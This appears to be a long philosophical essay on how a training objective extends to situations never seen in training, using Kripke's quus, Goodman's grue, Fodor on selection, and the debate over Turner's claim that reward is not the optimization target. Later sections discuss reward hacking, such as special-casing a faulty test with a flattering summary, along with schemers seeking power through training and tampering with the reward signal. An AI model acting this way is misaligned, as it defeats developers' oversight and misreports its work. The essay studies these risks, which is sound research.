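In a simulated maze, the reward program's code works very well as a standard for the correct extension, because anyone can run it on a blue door and see what reward it returns.

The reward implied by a program's text can differ from the reward the machine computes. Suppose a reward program counts the coins an agent collects by adding 1 each time, and the machine stores the count in eight bits, so that the number after 255 is 0. No training episode contains more than 200 coins. After deployment the agent collects 300 and receives a reward of $300-256=44$. The machine has made an error if the text means ordinary addition. But if the text means whatever the machine does with it, 44 is the correct reward, and an agent that stops at 255 coins earns the highest possible reward.

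This example is a version of Kripke's quus in a real computer. All the training rewards fit both readings, and rereading the line that adds 1 doesn't help us choose between them. Kripke's sceptic considers and rejects ten kinds of fact, including facts about machines, such as calculators, that are supposed to embody our intention to add. A manual for the programming language might show the developers exactly how the 44 arises, but they would still call it a bug, meaning that they wanted something else.

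### What the designers had in mind

The best case that intentions could make one extension correct comes from Fodor's *Against Darwinism*, an essay about natural selection. Fodor imagines that Granny breeds zinnias to sell at the market, where the plants with the most elaborate roots happen to fetch the best prices. She would pick the same plants whether she cared about money or roots, but there is still a fact about which she selects for, because she has money in mind. Her intention also determines what she would choose if the plants that fetched the best prices had short roots or none.

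Developers are in Granny's position. They choose which models to keep with a purpose in mind, and if the purpose was to reach doors, an agent that walks to a red key has departed from it. Most people probably mean this when they say a model has misunderstood its task.

But Kripke's puzzle is itself about intentions. The designers of a delivery robot may never have thought about a customer who has moved to the hospital, and they may have meant neither for the parcel to follow the customer nor for it to go to the door. Different designers may also have had different ideas of the job. Asking them now gives us a new decision, which is useful for the next version of the robot but doesn't show what they meant at the time.

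Intentions also conflict with the training rewards. If evaluators mistakenly approved 30 faulty programs out of 1,000, the intended rule gives those programs a reward of 0, although training gave them 1. An extension must match the rewards used in training, so the intended rule isn't an extension of this objective.

If we let intentions decide anyway, so that the base objective by definition has its intended value in every new situation, outer misalignment can exist only in the training cases. This narrows one of the field's main distinctions, between outer and inner misalignment. The farm of captive programmers is then clearly inner misalignment, since nobody intended useless print statements, but we reached that verdict by deciding that the reward outside training was good.

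### What the evaluators would say

You might answer Kripke's sceptic that you *would* have said 125 if asked. On this dispositional view, to mean addition is to be disposed to give sums, much as a glass is fragile because it would shatter if struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. The view suits human ratings well, since an evaluator who has seen only red doors is presumably disposed to approve of a blue one. That disposition already existed during training, so in a sense the missing reward for the blue door did too.

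*Rethinking Evaluation* considers the same argument for objective functions. An objective that determines how probable a token should be in each type of context supports counterfactuals, as a disposition does, and applies to new instances. But one can ask how anyone knows that it is a disposition to plus rather than to quus.

Kripke's sceptic has several objections to the dispositional view. Our dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. Our dispositions therefore fit both addition and a function that agrees with addition except that it returns 5 for those numbers. We are also disposed to make mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would like to say that she means addition and gets it wrong, but we can't if her meaning is whatever she is disposed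 to answer, because her answers then define what is right.

This objection transfers directly to evaluators. Suppose a rater checks the facts in reports of up to two pages, and approves longer reports if they look well organised:

$$\text{approval}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ if } x \text{ is accurate} & \text{up to two pages}\\ 1 \text{ if } x \text{ is tidy} & \text{beyond two pages}\end{cases}$$

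All the reports in training were short. Suppose the rater would approve long reports that are tidy but false. If the objective is whatever the rater would say, a model that later writes such reports satisfies it. Most of us would object that the rater is wrong about long reports, but that objection requires a standard other than the rater's dispositions.

Kripke's sceptic also has an answer to the proposal that the correct extension is what the rater would say with more time and knowledge. Nobody knows what a person would say when adding enormous numbers if their brain were "stuffed with sufficient extra matter"; they might go mad. We can find out what an evaluator says after a free week, but an evaluator who could hold ten million lines of code in mind is closer to Kripke's case. If we define the ideal conditions as those in which the evaluator judges *correctly*, we assume the standard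 we were looking for.

Developers can supply a fact that picks out one extension by naming a procedure they could actually carry out, such as a majority vote of five engineers who have two days and can run the code. If each engineer is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 94% of the time, which is a good reason to prefer the panel to one engineer. But this calculation makes sense only if "right" means something other than "what the panel decides", and a larger panel doesn't correct an error that all its members share. Naming the procedure also leaves open why the model should follow the panel when the panel is wrong.

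### Correction by a community

In the solution that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, we stop looking for a fact about the individual speaker that settles what she means. We may say that someone means plus if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. Other people correct a child who gives odd answers, and talk of right and wrong answers belongs to this practice. The nearest equivalent in training is a group of people who keep examining what the model does, argue about hard cases and correct the model.

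*Rethinking Evaluation* identifies what is missing when we apply this to models. An ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, but a model at test time is tested against a benchmark, which is a record of past judgements about fixed cases. A benchmark of 5,000 questions is finite, like the list of sums, so a quus-like function can fit it too. The people who wrote the questions could object to a bizarre answer elsewhere, but only if they are still around to see it.

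Wright (1984) argues in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* that a community does no better than a lone speaker at providing objective meaning. The community, too, has worked out only finitely many sums. This hardly matters for a blue door, because people will agree as soon as they see one. Developers can use a communal standard to reach a verdict on a situation that no one has examined, but it would be misleading to say that the verdict already existed.

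### The simplest continuation

Treating the simplest extension as the correct one would seem to rule out quus, which looks like a needlessly complicated way to continue a series of sums. However, which extension is simplest depends on the vocabulary used to describe it, as Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" shows. In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue" because the definition of "grue" needs a date. But suppose a thing is "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is green and nobody does. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green": a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is bleen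 and nobody does.

Simplicity therefore depends on the vocabulary. Goodman himself proposed favouring words with a good record of use in past predictions, which he called entrenched. This rules out "grue" but not "red", which is as well entrenched as "door".

Lewis shows in *New Work* that any theory can be stated simply if any vocabulary is allowed. For any theory, we can introduce a predicate $F$ that applies to exactly the things in worlds where the theory is true. The whole theory then has the single axiom "everything is $F$". The same method works for rewards. If "zed" applies to whatever objects some absurd reward function values at 1, then "reach a zed" is as short a rule as "reach a door".

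Lewis holds that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Sharing an electric charge makes things really similar, whatever words we use, while both being grue doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* contrasts the few natural properties with the set of all properties, which draws every possible distinction and so singles out none. On Lewis's view, we should compare theories for simplicity only after stating them in terms of natural properties.

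Lewis also uses naturalness to answer Kripke. Quadding, unlike adding, involves doing something different when the numbers get large, so Lewis calls it "worse by a disjunction". If a person's brain and behaviour fit both, addition "can win by default", and the person intends to add. Someone could intend to quadd, but they would have to go out of their way, for instance by announcing that they will start quadding tomorrow. Lewis thinks that part of what it is for a thought to be about something is that the thing is reasonably natural, so he doesn't regard the default to addition as a psychological discovery about people.

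This would help considerably with training objectives, because it would exclude almost all of the $k^m$ extensions, such as a rule that rewards doors on weekdays and keys on Sundays. But developers actually disagree about the extensions that remain, and among those naturalness can favour the wrong one. Lewis treats "containing rapidly moving molecules" as fairly natural and "containing whatever plays the role of heat" as much less so, because all sorts of things could play that role. A door is also whatever plays a certain role, in this case in a wall, so by this test redness may well be the more natural of the two properties, although colours have complications of their own. Similarly, a click on a button has sharper boundaries than the usefulness of a change to a program.

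A symmetry can sometimes pick out exactly one extension, as naturalness is supposed to do. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) looks for a mathematical description of functions on lists that continue in the same way as the lists get longer. The condition in its title is that deleting certain elements before applying the function gives the same result as deleting them afterwards. Reversal satisfies this condition. Suppose we know only that such a function turns 1, 2 into 2, 1; 1, 3 into 3, 1; and 2, 3 into 3, 2. If it only rearranges the elements of 1, 2, 3, its output must have 2 before 1, 3 before 1 and 3 before 2, so the output must be 3, 2, 1. A function that reverses lists of up to twenty elements but leaves longer ones unchanged breaks the condition when lists reach twenty-one elements. The examples on short lists determine the answers on long ones only because we assumed the symmetry,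 which the examples don't establish.

### Simplicity and the preferences of imperfect people

Lewis doubted that we could work out what people want by choosing the simplest interpretation of their behaviour. Suppose an interpretation assigns someone beliefs and desires that make sense of everything they would do in response to any evidence. We can then swap the values it assigns to two possible worlds that would look the same to this person and in which they would act the same way. If the person considers the worlds equally probable, the new interpretation makes sense of exactly the same behaviour, but it may assign them a desire that everything out of their sight be horrible. To exclude such interpretations, Lewis relies on principles of charity, under which we attribute attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived that person's life.

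In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a related result for inverse reinforcement learning. They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. We observe the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and have to infer $p$ and $R$ from it.

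Take someone who always chooses cake over fruit. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What it makes of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Rational, and likes cake |
| Chooses the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Perfectly irrational, and dislikes cake |
| Chooses cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Has no preferences |
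| Chooses the highest reward unless there are sweets in sight | 0 | 1 | Wants to eat well, and has a weak will |

Watching the person in more environments removes the ambiguity that Amin and Singh studied, but not this one, because the planner can account for whatever the person does. An assistant that makes no assumptions about planners can't even limit its worst possible loss very well. With rewards between −1 and 1, an assistant that always serves cake loses 2 per meal if the person values fruit at 1 and cake at −1. Serving each half the time reduces the greatest possible loss to 1, and no other policy does better. This agrees with a general result, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work, that every policy has some reward function under which its loss is at least half of the worst loss possible.

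The natural next step is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Take any pair $(p,R)$ that fits. A short addition to its program computes the policy $\pi=p(R)$, and another short addition wraps the policy in the planner $p_\pi$, which ignores rewards and always follows $\pi$. Therefore

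$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(p,R) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the additions. This holds for *every* pair that fits, including the simplest, so the reading on which the person has no preferences is always within $c$ of the minimum. The same goes for the fully rational reading and the perfectly irrational one. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward is also a short operation, so a sensible account of a person has a rival of similar complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite.

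Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is considerably more complex than these degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. Cultures differ in how they judge such behaviour, and the same person may judge it differently after hearing an argument. None of this information is in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim about complexity as a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments, whereas the inequality above is a theorem.

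The theorem holds only for computer languages in which the additions are short, and one can invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0, a loophole that goes back to Goodman. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if $c$ is small enough by our intuitive judgement, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what a reasonable language is. Hypotheses of "similar complexity" can also differ in probability. If each extra bit halves the probability of a hypothesis, a difference of ten bits makes one reading about a thousand times more probable than its opposite, but the proof doesn't establish which of the two is more probable.

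They propose adding "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must share such assumptions, since we often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. This is close to Lewis's charity. They describe one attempt, then under review, as promising. It starts with a flexible model of the planner as noisily rational and adapts the model to fit a person with systematic biases. This method rejects the theorem's premise, because it begins with an assumption about how rational people are.

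The result concerns people's preferences, but it also affects the evaluator standard. A rating is behaviour that reflects both the rater's values and the rater's errors. To find out what the raters would approve of if they made no errors, developers have to separate the two, and they can't do that from the ratings alone, however many they collect.

### Do learners settle on the same rule anyway?

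A more optimistic argument is based on facts about the world rather than about language. If some ways of grouping things are much more useful for prediction than others, any capable learner should discover them, so networks and people will end up with largely the same concepts. John Wentworth has defended this idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis. Experiments can test this hypothesis, which is an advantage over Lewis's naturalness.

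Experiments with simple algorithms give some direct evidence that a network can learn the intended extension even when many others are possible. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), networks with a spatial memory learned tasks such as reversing a string of symbols. Three networks trained on strings of at most five symbols all learned to reverse strings without error, even one of a million symbols.

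Binary addition went less smoothly. Training on inputs of up to ten symbols left room for what the study calls a quus, a rule that agreed with addition on the training sums but departed from it beyond them, more so at the higher bits. Training on up to twenty symbols almost eliminated this rule, and the rule learned instead could add hundred-bit numbers. Across several tasks, 18 runs reached the study's threshold for their task despite training on at most three or five symbols. Only five of them extrapolated, and three of those were the reversal networks. Convergence on the intended rule therefore depends on the task and the amount of training. *Filter Equivariant Functions* warns that an ordinary network trained on lists of up to 20 elements may fail at 20,000 or well before.

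Algorithms are also a favourable case, because people wouldn't think of a serious competitor to addition. At the blue door, "door" competes with "red", which people and networks can both learn. Shared concepts shorten the list of candidates, but learners who share "door" and "red" could still disagree about which one the reward was for.

### What training selected for

Training kept the parameters that led to reward and discarded others, so the correct extension might be the one it selected them for. Fodor's essay raises a problem for this proposal. Frogs that snap at flies do better than frogs that don't. Suppose that in the frogs' surroundings all the flies, and only the flies, are "ambient black nuisances". Any process that selects frogs that catch flies then also selects frogs that catch ambient black nuisances. To claim that it selects *for* catching flies is to claim something about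 other circumstances, such as a pond where most of the small black things in the air are pellets. Granny's intentions would settle what she selects for in such a case, but natural selection has no intentions. Fodor rejects attempts to supply them by invoking Mother Nature: "Nothing cramps one's causal powers like not existing".

Like evolution, a training algorithm has no mind. It adjusts the agent towards whatever was followed by reward, and when the agent is rewarded for reaching a red door, that includes both reaching a door and reaching something red. Harnad's *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution* also connects the two processes, but rejects Fodor's worry about both. It argues that traits that occur together are no problem for a theory of evolution or of learning by reward, because success can depend on one trait while the other merely accompanies it.

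In a letter to the *London Review of Books*, Blackburn (2007) gives the causal reply in more detail. Every animal with eyes also carries the slight extra weight of the proteins in them. Sensitivity to light gives the advantage and the weight doesn't, so selection was for sensitivity to light. Fodor had asked whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. Blackburn points to hares and ptarmigan that change colour with the seasons to argue that camouflage helps everywhere, while whiteness helps only where it provides camouflage. In the same exchange, Lewens proposes dyeing the bears green to see whether they do worse. This would distinguish selection for white fur from selection for warm fur. Lewens grants that it wouldn't distinguish selection for whiteness from selection for matching the snow, but he sees no harm in that, since the bears match the snow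 *by* being white.

We can test the red-door case by repainting a door blue. If the program reads only the object's type, it still gives the reward, so training rewarded doors. But this tests the reward program on a blue door, and it establishes the result no more firmly than the program's text already did. Poole's *Bear necessities* reports a rejoinder by Fodor that includes the same observation, that the rival hypotheses support different counterfactuals and can be separated in cases where one trait occurs without the other. Training did not include any such cases.

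The causal test can also be applied in two places. The program gave the reward because the object the agent reached was a door. Inside the agent, though, a circuit that detects red may have caused it to reach the doors. Lewens quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's definition, under which there is selection for a property if having it causes success. If the circuit did cause the agent to succeed in these mazes, then training selected for detecting red. So "reaching doors" and "detecting red" could both be reasonable answers to the question of what the agent was selected for.

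When humans are the evaluators, the test favours a reading that few developers would welcome. In the pull-request case, usefulness led the programmers to click "merge", and the click led to the recorded reward. Changing the click would change the reward even if the request's usefulness stayed the same, but changing its usefulness would have no effect if the click stayed the same. The click is therefore a better candidate than usefulness for what training selected for, and the recorded number is a better candidate still. A standard based on what training selected for tends to favour the last link before the algorithm, and on that reading tampering counts as success.

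### Written rules for models

Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, under names such as "constitution" or "model specification". Such a document combines several of the standards, because it is a text, it records what the designers intended, and human or artificial graders can consult it. It can also cover situations in which no reward was given. For example, a sentence stating that doors of any colour count would settle whether the blue door does.

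Kripke's regress applies to these documents as it does to any other rule. To explain addition, you might describe it as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. The sceptic replies that by "count" you have always meant "quount", which differs from counting in cases you haven't met. Similarly, a hypothetical clause that forbids a model to help users deceive others leaves it unclear whether the ban covers a surprise party or a bluff about the highest price a buyer will pay. The developers could define deception as causing a false belief against someone's interests. That would permit the party, but to settle the bluff they would still have to say whether it is against a seller's interests to accept a price the seller was willing to take.

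In practice the regress stops much sooner than the sceptic allows. No competent reader takes the clause to forbid deception only until 2100, and Lewis's presumption in favour of natural readings explains why the drafters needn't rule that reading out. A written rule can easily eliminate nearly all the bizarre extensions and many ordinary ones. Sensible readers will still disagree about the bluff and cases like it. Somebody then has to decide, and the decision adds to the rule. If the developers record these rulings and keep correcting the model by them, the document belongs to a practice like the one that holds speakers to the meaning of "plus". A document they publish once and never revisit is more like the frozen benchmark.

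A document can also contradict the rewards. If graders rewarded flattery that the text forbids, the text fails as an extension, as the designers' intentions did, because it assigns different values to cases that occurred in training. How much such documents shape a model's behavior depends on how developers use them in training, but they can serve as a standard either way. When a model flatters its users, a developer can point to the published rule it broke without knowing what reward the flattery would have earned.

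## Is reward a goal for the model to match?

The search for a correct extension assumes that a model ought to match its training objective. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes that assumption. Turner predicts that agents trained by reinforcement learning won't mainly value reward. He also claims that a reward is only an event that changes a network, and doesn't express how good outcomes are compared with each other, as a utility function does. If he is right, a blue door that no agent reached caused no change, and there is no missing judgment about blue doors to recover.

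Either claim could be true without the other. A network might come to value reward even if reward is just a signal that changes networks, and an agent that ignores reward might still have been trained on a good description of what its developers wanted.

### The robot and the button

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press triggers an update to the robot's network. The network's computations at that moment involve trash and cans, so the update strengthens computations like "if there is trash in the middle of the picture, grab it". Turner would replace "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something its recipient must like.

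Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates, and considers pressing it. It can foresee that this would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, but nothing in the network makes that attractive, because the earlier presses trained the robot to move trash into cans.

In the simplest policy-gradient method, the update after an action $a$ in a state $s$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

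Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. This gradient depends on the network and on what the robot did. The return $G$ multiplies the gradient, so a return of 2 makes the step twice as long as a return of 1, and a negative return reverses the step. This works even if the network doesn't represent $G$ anywhere.

Which computations grow stronger therefore depends partly on which ones were already active. Someone who eats pizza with friends may have been thinking about the friends and the way to the shop, and the pleasure of eating reinforces those thoughts. But if they were also thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the pleasure reinforces that thought too, and they become a little more like someone who acts for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that reward-seeking could develop this way, but he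 sees no reason to expect an untrained robot to start with thoughts about reward. If the robot works in a blue room, it could just as well start with the thought that putting trash away leads to blue walls.

This comparison works for a network that starts out knowing nothing. But before a language model receives its first reward, it has read a great deal about rewards, graders and exams, and hardly anything that treats blue walls as a reason to tidy up. In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't learn a model of the environment to plan with. In 2025 he wrote that he hadn't understood in 2022 that pretraining on text would make thoughts about reward available early in reinforcement learning. He now thinks training on human feedback may well reinforce those thoughts, and leaves the question to experiment.

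He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. The training versions of o3 that increasingly sided with an imaginary grader against users came close to passing this test. The general forecast that trained models won't mainly value reward therefore looks weaker than it did in 2022. The o3 results don't affect the claim about what reward is, since the updates could have built an interest in graders the same way they built the robot's interest in trash.

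### Does training have to converge on reward?

Some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably converge on a policy that maximizes reward, so it seems that a robot trained with them couldn't have other interests. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of the estimated value of every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. Suppose staying at home earns a reward of 1 per step, and a drug 50 steps away would give a single reward of 1,000. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, staying at home forever is worth $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, and the drug is worth $0.95^{50}\times 1{,}000$, or about 77. Once the drug's value has been passed back to the home state, the agent sets off for the drug.

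Turner uses an example of this kind to show that the theorem requires the algorithm to take account of every state, including the one with the drug. Neither a person who has never tried the drug nor a robot that has never pressed the button has such an entry to pass back. If the robot presses the button with a probability of one in a million per episode, there is a 99% chance that it never does so in 10,000 episodes, in which case the button's reward affects none of its updates. An agent that did try everything would soon destroy itself, so nobody builds capable agents that way. To prevent accidental presses early in training, Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

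In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano objects that a policy that chooses whatever will probably be rewarded tends to get more reward than one that tries to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Incomplete exploration prevents this only if reward and task completion coincide perfectly in practice.

Lukas Finnveden's contribution to the same discussion shows when each of them is likely to be right. If reward departs from the task only when the AI seizes the button, training doesn't push an agent that never tries this towards reward. The more realistic case for language models is human ratings, which usually depart from the task in many small ways. Suppose raters predictably misjudge one answer in twenty. An agent that always gives the correct answer earns 0.95 on average, while one that predicts the raters' judgments earns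 1, and this difference is present throughout training even if no one touches a button.

Steven Byrnes would soften Turner's claim to say that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward. An agent might come to like completing tasks before it has learned much about reward, and then, once it is clever enough, avoid experiences that would change what it likes. Turner makes a similar argument. A robot that wants trash in cans can foresee that pressing the button would make it want button presses, and the trash would then stay on the floor. Most goals give an agent this kind of reason to avoid the button.

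Jacob Cannell finds such an agent strange, because it can predict how a reward would change it but takes no interest in the reward. He thinks a sensible agent that plans with a model would pursue the reward unless it had a reason not to. Turner replies that people noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it long before they knew about the brain's reward circuitry. So his robot is possible, though we can't infer from this how often training would produce one.

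Another argument is that developers keep the agents that earn the most reward, so selection seems likely to produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care about it. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching a red object. Similarly, in Fodor's example, selection for frogs that snap at flies is equally selection for frogs that snap at ambient black nuisances. Turner's reply shows that selection doesn't prove agents will want reward, but it doesn't favor the intended goal either. When ratings differ from how well the task was done, selection favors agents that get high ratings.

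### Agents that look the reward up

Some agents use a reward function while they act. Suppose a robot simulates 1,000 plans, scores each with its reward program and carries out the one with the highest score. The program is the robot's criterion for choosing, so the value it returns at a blue door affects what the robot does there, even if no blue door occurred in training. By contrast, a reward that was never given can't influence an agent that was only shaped by past rewards.

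Turner accepts planners of this kind as exceptions. The best-known is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner considers it irrelevant in practice because he knows of no real training method that approaches it. He also doesn't expect reward maximization from an agent that searches ahead but relies on a trained network to evaluate the positions it reaches. He suspects that whether an agent maximizes reward depends on how much of its computation is search at run time.

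Even when a trained agent doesn't pursue reward, the people who develop training algorithms generally design them to achieve high reward. Capabilities researchers compare methods by the reward their agents get, the data and computing power they need, and the range of tasks they can handle. A method that does well in these comparisons may be better at producing reward maximizers than one chosen for a small experiment. One easily tested prediction is that an agent trained with Dreamer, a very general reinforcement-learning method, would look more like a reward maximizer in a cheese maze than the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained.

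In a thought experiment from the same debate, aliens train a captive human to predict alien text. After every wrong answer, they operate on the captive's brain to make the right answer more likely. Then the instructor leaves the answer key where the captive can see it. From then on, the captive answers almost perfectly, making an occasional deliberate mistake to avoid suspicion. The captive wants the operations to stop and doesn't care about the score or the alien text.

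### Motives that earn the same reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in December 2025 to deal with cases like this. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation in an AI that influences the AI's actions. A pattern gains influence if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. To see how well a motive would do, one works out how an AI with that motive would act in training and how those actions would affect the motive's influence.

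Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes out of ten, plus a score from a reward model, and one of the tests is wrong. A correct program passes the other nine tests and gets a score of 6, for a total of 15. A program that special-cases the faulty test and comes with a more flattering summary passes all ten and gets a score of 8, for a total of 18.

| What the agent wants | Program it submits | Reward | Likely behaviour after training |
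|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Special case | 18 | Acts as if somebody might still be grading |
| Long-term power, for which it has to survive training | Special case | 18 | Tries to gain power when it can |
| Passing tests in some contexts, pleasing readers in others | Special case | 18 | Depends on the mixture, and may stay close to its behaviour in training |
| What the developers intended | Honest program | 15 | Does the job properly |

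The agent that wants long-term power is a *schemer*. It pursues selection because being selected would lead to something it values. Mallen and Shlegeris call the mixture of motives a *kludge*. Turner's picture of reward as a chisel fits kludges best, since each reward shapes whatever happened to be active in that context. But the reward-seeker, the schemer and a suitably tuned kludge all do as well as possible in training.

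The honest agent scores worst because the reward is flawed. This makes the intended motive less likely but doesn't rule it out. Training doesn't optimize behaviour perfectly, and many current models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward. Training could also change an agent's beliefs instead of its wants. An agent that gets less reward for its honest program may conclude that the developers *want* special cases for faulty tests. It would then cheat to be helpful. Unlike a schemer, it could be corrected by a developer explaining the mistake.

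Something other than reward must determine which of the motives that earn 18 the model learns. A bias towards simple solutions might favour a single motive that works everywhere, while a bias towards quick ones might favour a kludge, which can skip the reasoning about why a high score is useful. There are many more possible long-term goals than ways to want reward, and nearly all of those goals could turn an agent into a schemer. But a critic of the model pointed out that this count means nothing without facts about which networks training tends to find. The count of $k^m$ extensions had the same problem.

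The order of events in training may also matter. An agent penalized early on for a crude trick may never try the subtle version that would have earned more reward. The behavioral selection model handles such histories badly because it is based on which motives would be strengthened in a typical episode. Mallen has since added that an AI's reflection on its own motives, which this model leaves out, might be the dominant cause of those motives.

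### When reward-seeking spreads

A toy model from 2026 makes the competition between reward-seeking and ordinary skill more precise. On a given task, let $p$ be the probability that the AI reasons about how to get rewarded. Its expected reward is $r$ when it does and $l$ when it relies on skills local to that task:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,r + (1-p)\,l$$

Suppose we parameterize $p$ and $l$ by their log-odds, which keeps them between 0 and 1, and train by gradient ascent on expected reward. The log-odds of reward-seeking then rise in proportion to $p(1-p)(r-l)$, and those of the local skill in proportion to $(1-p)\,l(1-l)$. If reward-seeking is rare but effective, with $p=0.001$, $r=0.8$ and $l=0.4$, these rates are about 0.0004 and 0.24. The local skill therefore improves about 600 times as fast, and may catch up with reward-seeking before the AI has had much practice at it.

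This can change when there are many tasks. Reasoning about graders may help with all of them, whereas knowing how to escape from a maze doesn't help with writing sonnets. If gains in reward-seeking on one task carry over fully to all the others, and local skills don't carry over at all, then reward-seeking and local skills initially grow at the same rate with 600 such tasks. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied training has to be before it takes over. Simulations in which the tasks differed showed the same pattern.

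Turner anticipated part of this in 2022. He wrote that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward from many tasks at once, but that it would select equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. The toy model's result differs because of its assumption that reward-seeking earns more reward than local skill at the start. Pretraining affects the result through $p$, since a model pretrained on text about graders is more likely to think about them.

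In the model, every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and transfer between tasks is additive. Nobody has yet fitted the model to a real training run. Some general skills unrelated to reward, such as arithmetic, would also transfer between tasks. A sensible next step would be to train small language models in which researchers can set the quantities themselves, and see whether reward-seeking appears when the equations predict it.

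### Is the dispute only about a word?

Chris van Merwijk, who wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) with Hubinger and others, agrees with Turner that reward affects a model only by reinforcing computations already there, and doesn't encode the model's goal. He adds that the 2019 paper's account of deception depends on this mechanism, because a deceptive model can get itself reinforced by understanding how training works. But he sees nothing wrong with calling a criterion for reinforcement an "objective", and thinks we learn nothing more about how training works by refusing the word.

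Turner replies that the word "reward" is misleading. He points to reward shaping (potential shaping is one form), where developers reward an agent for progress without valuing each step in itself, so those rewards are not a list of what the developers care about.

The choice of words matters more when people decide what to work on. In his later essay against separating outer from inner alignment, Turner criticizes a strategy in which developers capture what they want in a loss function that stays correct even in strange situations, train the model on it, and try to make that loss the model's only goal. He thinks such robust grading is extremely hard, and unnecessary because only the rewards given during training can shape the model. In his view, developers should ask which rewards, on which data, would produce the kind of thinking they want.

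One commenter worried about a reward that fails once an AI has hidden a diamond from its evaluators. Turner answered that the rewards that matter are those in situations that occur. The commenter's other examples are harder to dismiss because they occur in training. The evaluators might make systematic mistakes, or accidentally show the AI some cubic zirconia among the diamonds. Someone still has to grade the training data correctly. Another reader accepted that loss only shapes a network but drew the opposite conclusion, that developers have even less control over the result than they thought.

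Richard Ngo has changed his view in a similar way, but thinks Turner states the point far too strongly. He would worry less about the extreme optima of an objective, which never come up in training, and more about how samples from it shape the agent's motivations. But he thinks better rewards are a very good way to move an agent towards the right kind of thinking, and he knows of few others. Turner doubts that anyone can tell which rewards are better in this sense, since nobody knows how to predict the thinking that a schedule of rewards will produce.

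None of them holds that a reward the model never received shaped it. They disagree about how much attention the reward deserves, but that disagreement doesn't rule out that a rule can serve as a standard without having caused anything. A traffic code's rules for roundabouts, for example, apply to a learner who has never encountered one. Turner's argument does show that developers can't treat the rewards they gave as that standard without first explaining why they gave them.

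### Whole systems and single plans

*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* describes a problem with comparing reward to a model's own objective, which would remain even if everybody agreed to call reward an objective. Training searches a set $S$ of systems, guided by a function $f: S \to \mathbb{R}$. In the game of Go, each member of $S$ is a complete program that takes a board position and returns a move. If one of these programs is a mesa-optimizer, it searches another set, $\Sigma$, which might contain possible continuations of the game, using its own function $g: \Sigma \to \mathbb{R}$. Because $f$ takes a whole program as input and $g$ takes a continuation, we cannot give both functions the same input to see whether they agree.

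The post therefore rejects the word "gap" for the relation between base objective and mesa-objective, because it implies that the right idea might close it. It concludes that robust alignment, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, is at best an odd extreme case and may be impossible. It also acknowledges that its formalization could be flawed, or that people tacitly compare the two functions in a way nobody has written down.

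A commenter answers with a pair of robots, one bent on making everything into paperclips and its rival on making everything into staples. Each ranks only its own actions, but the robots clearly want incompatible things, because their actions affect the same world. Another commenter constructs the missing comparison. Let $\varphi$ turn each internal option into an output, and suppose that $f$ is an average, over tasks $x$ from a distribution $\nu$, of a utility $u^*$ for the system's output $m(x)$:

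$$f(m) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}\big[u^*(x)(m(x))\big], \qquad u_m(x)(o) = \max_{\sigma:\,\varphi(\sigma)=o} g_x(\sigma)$$

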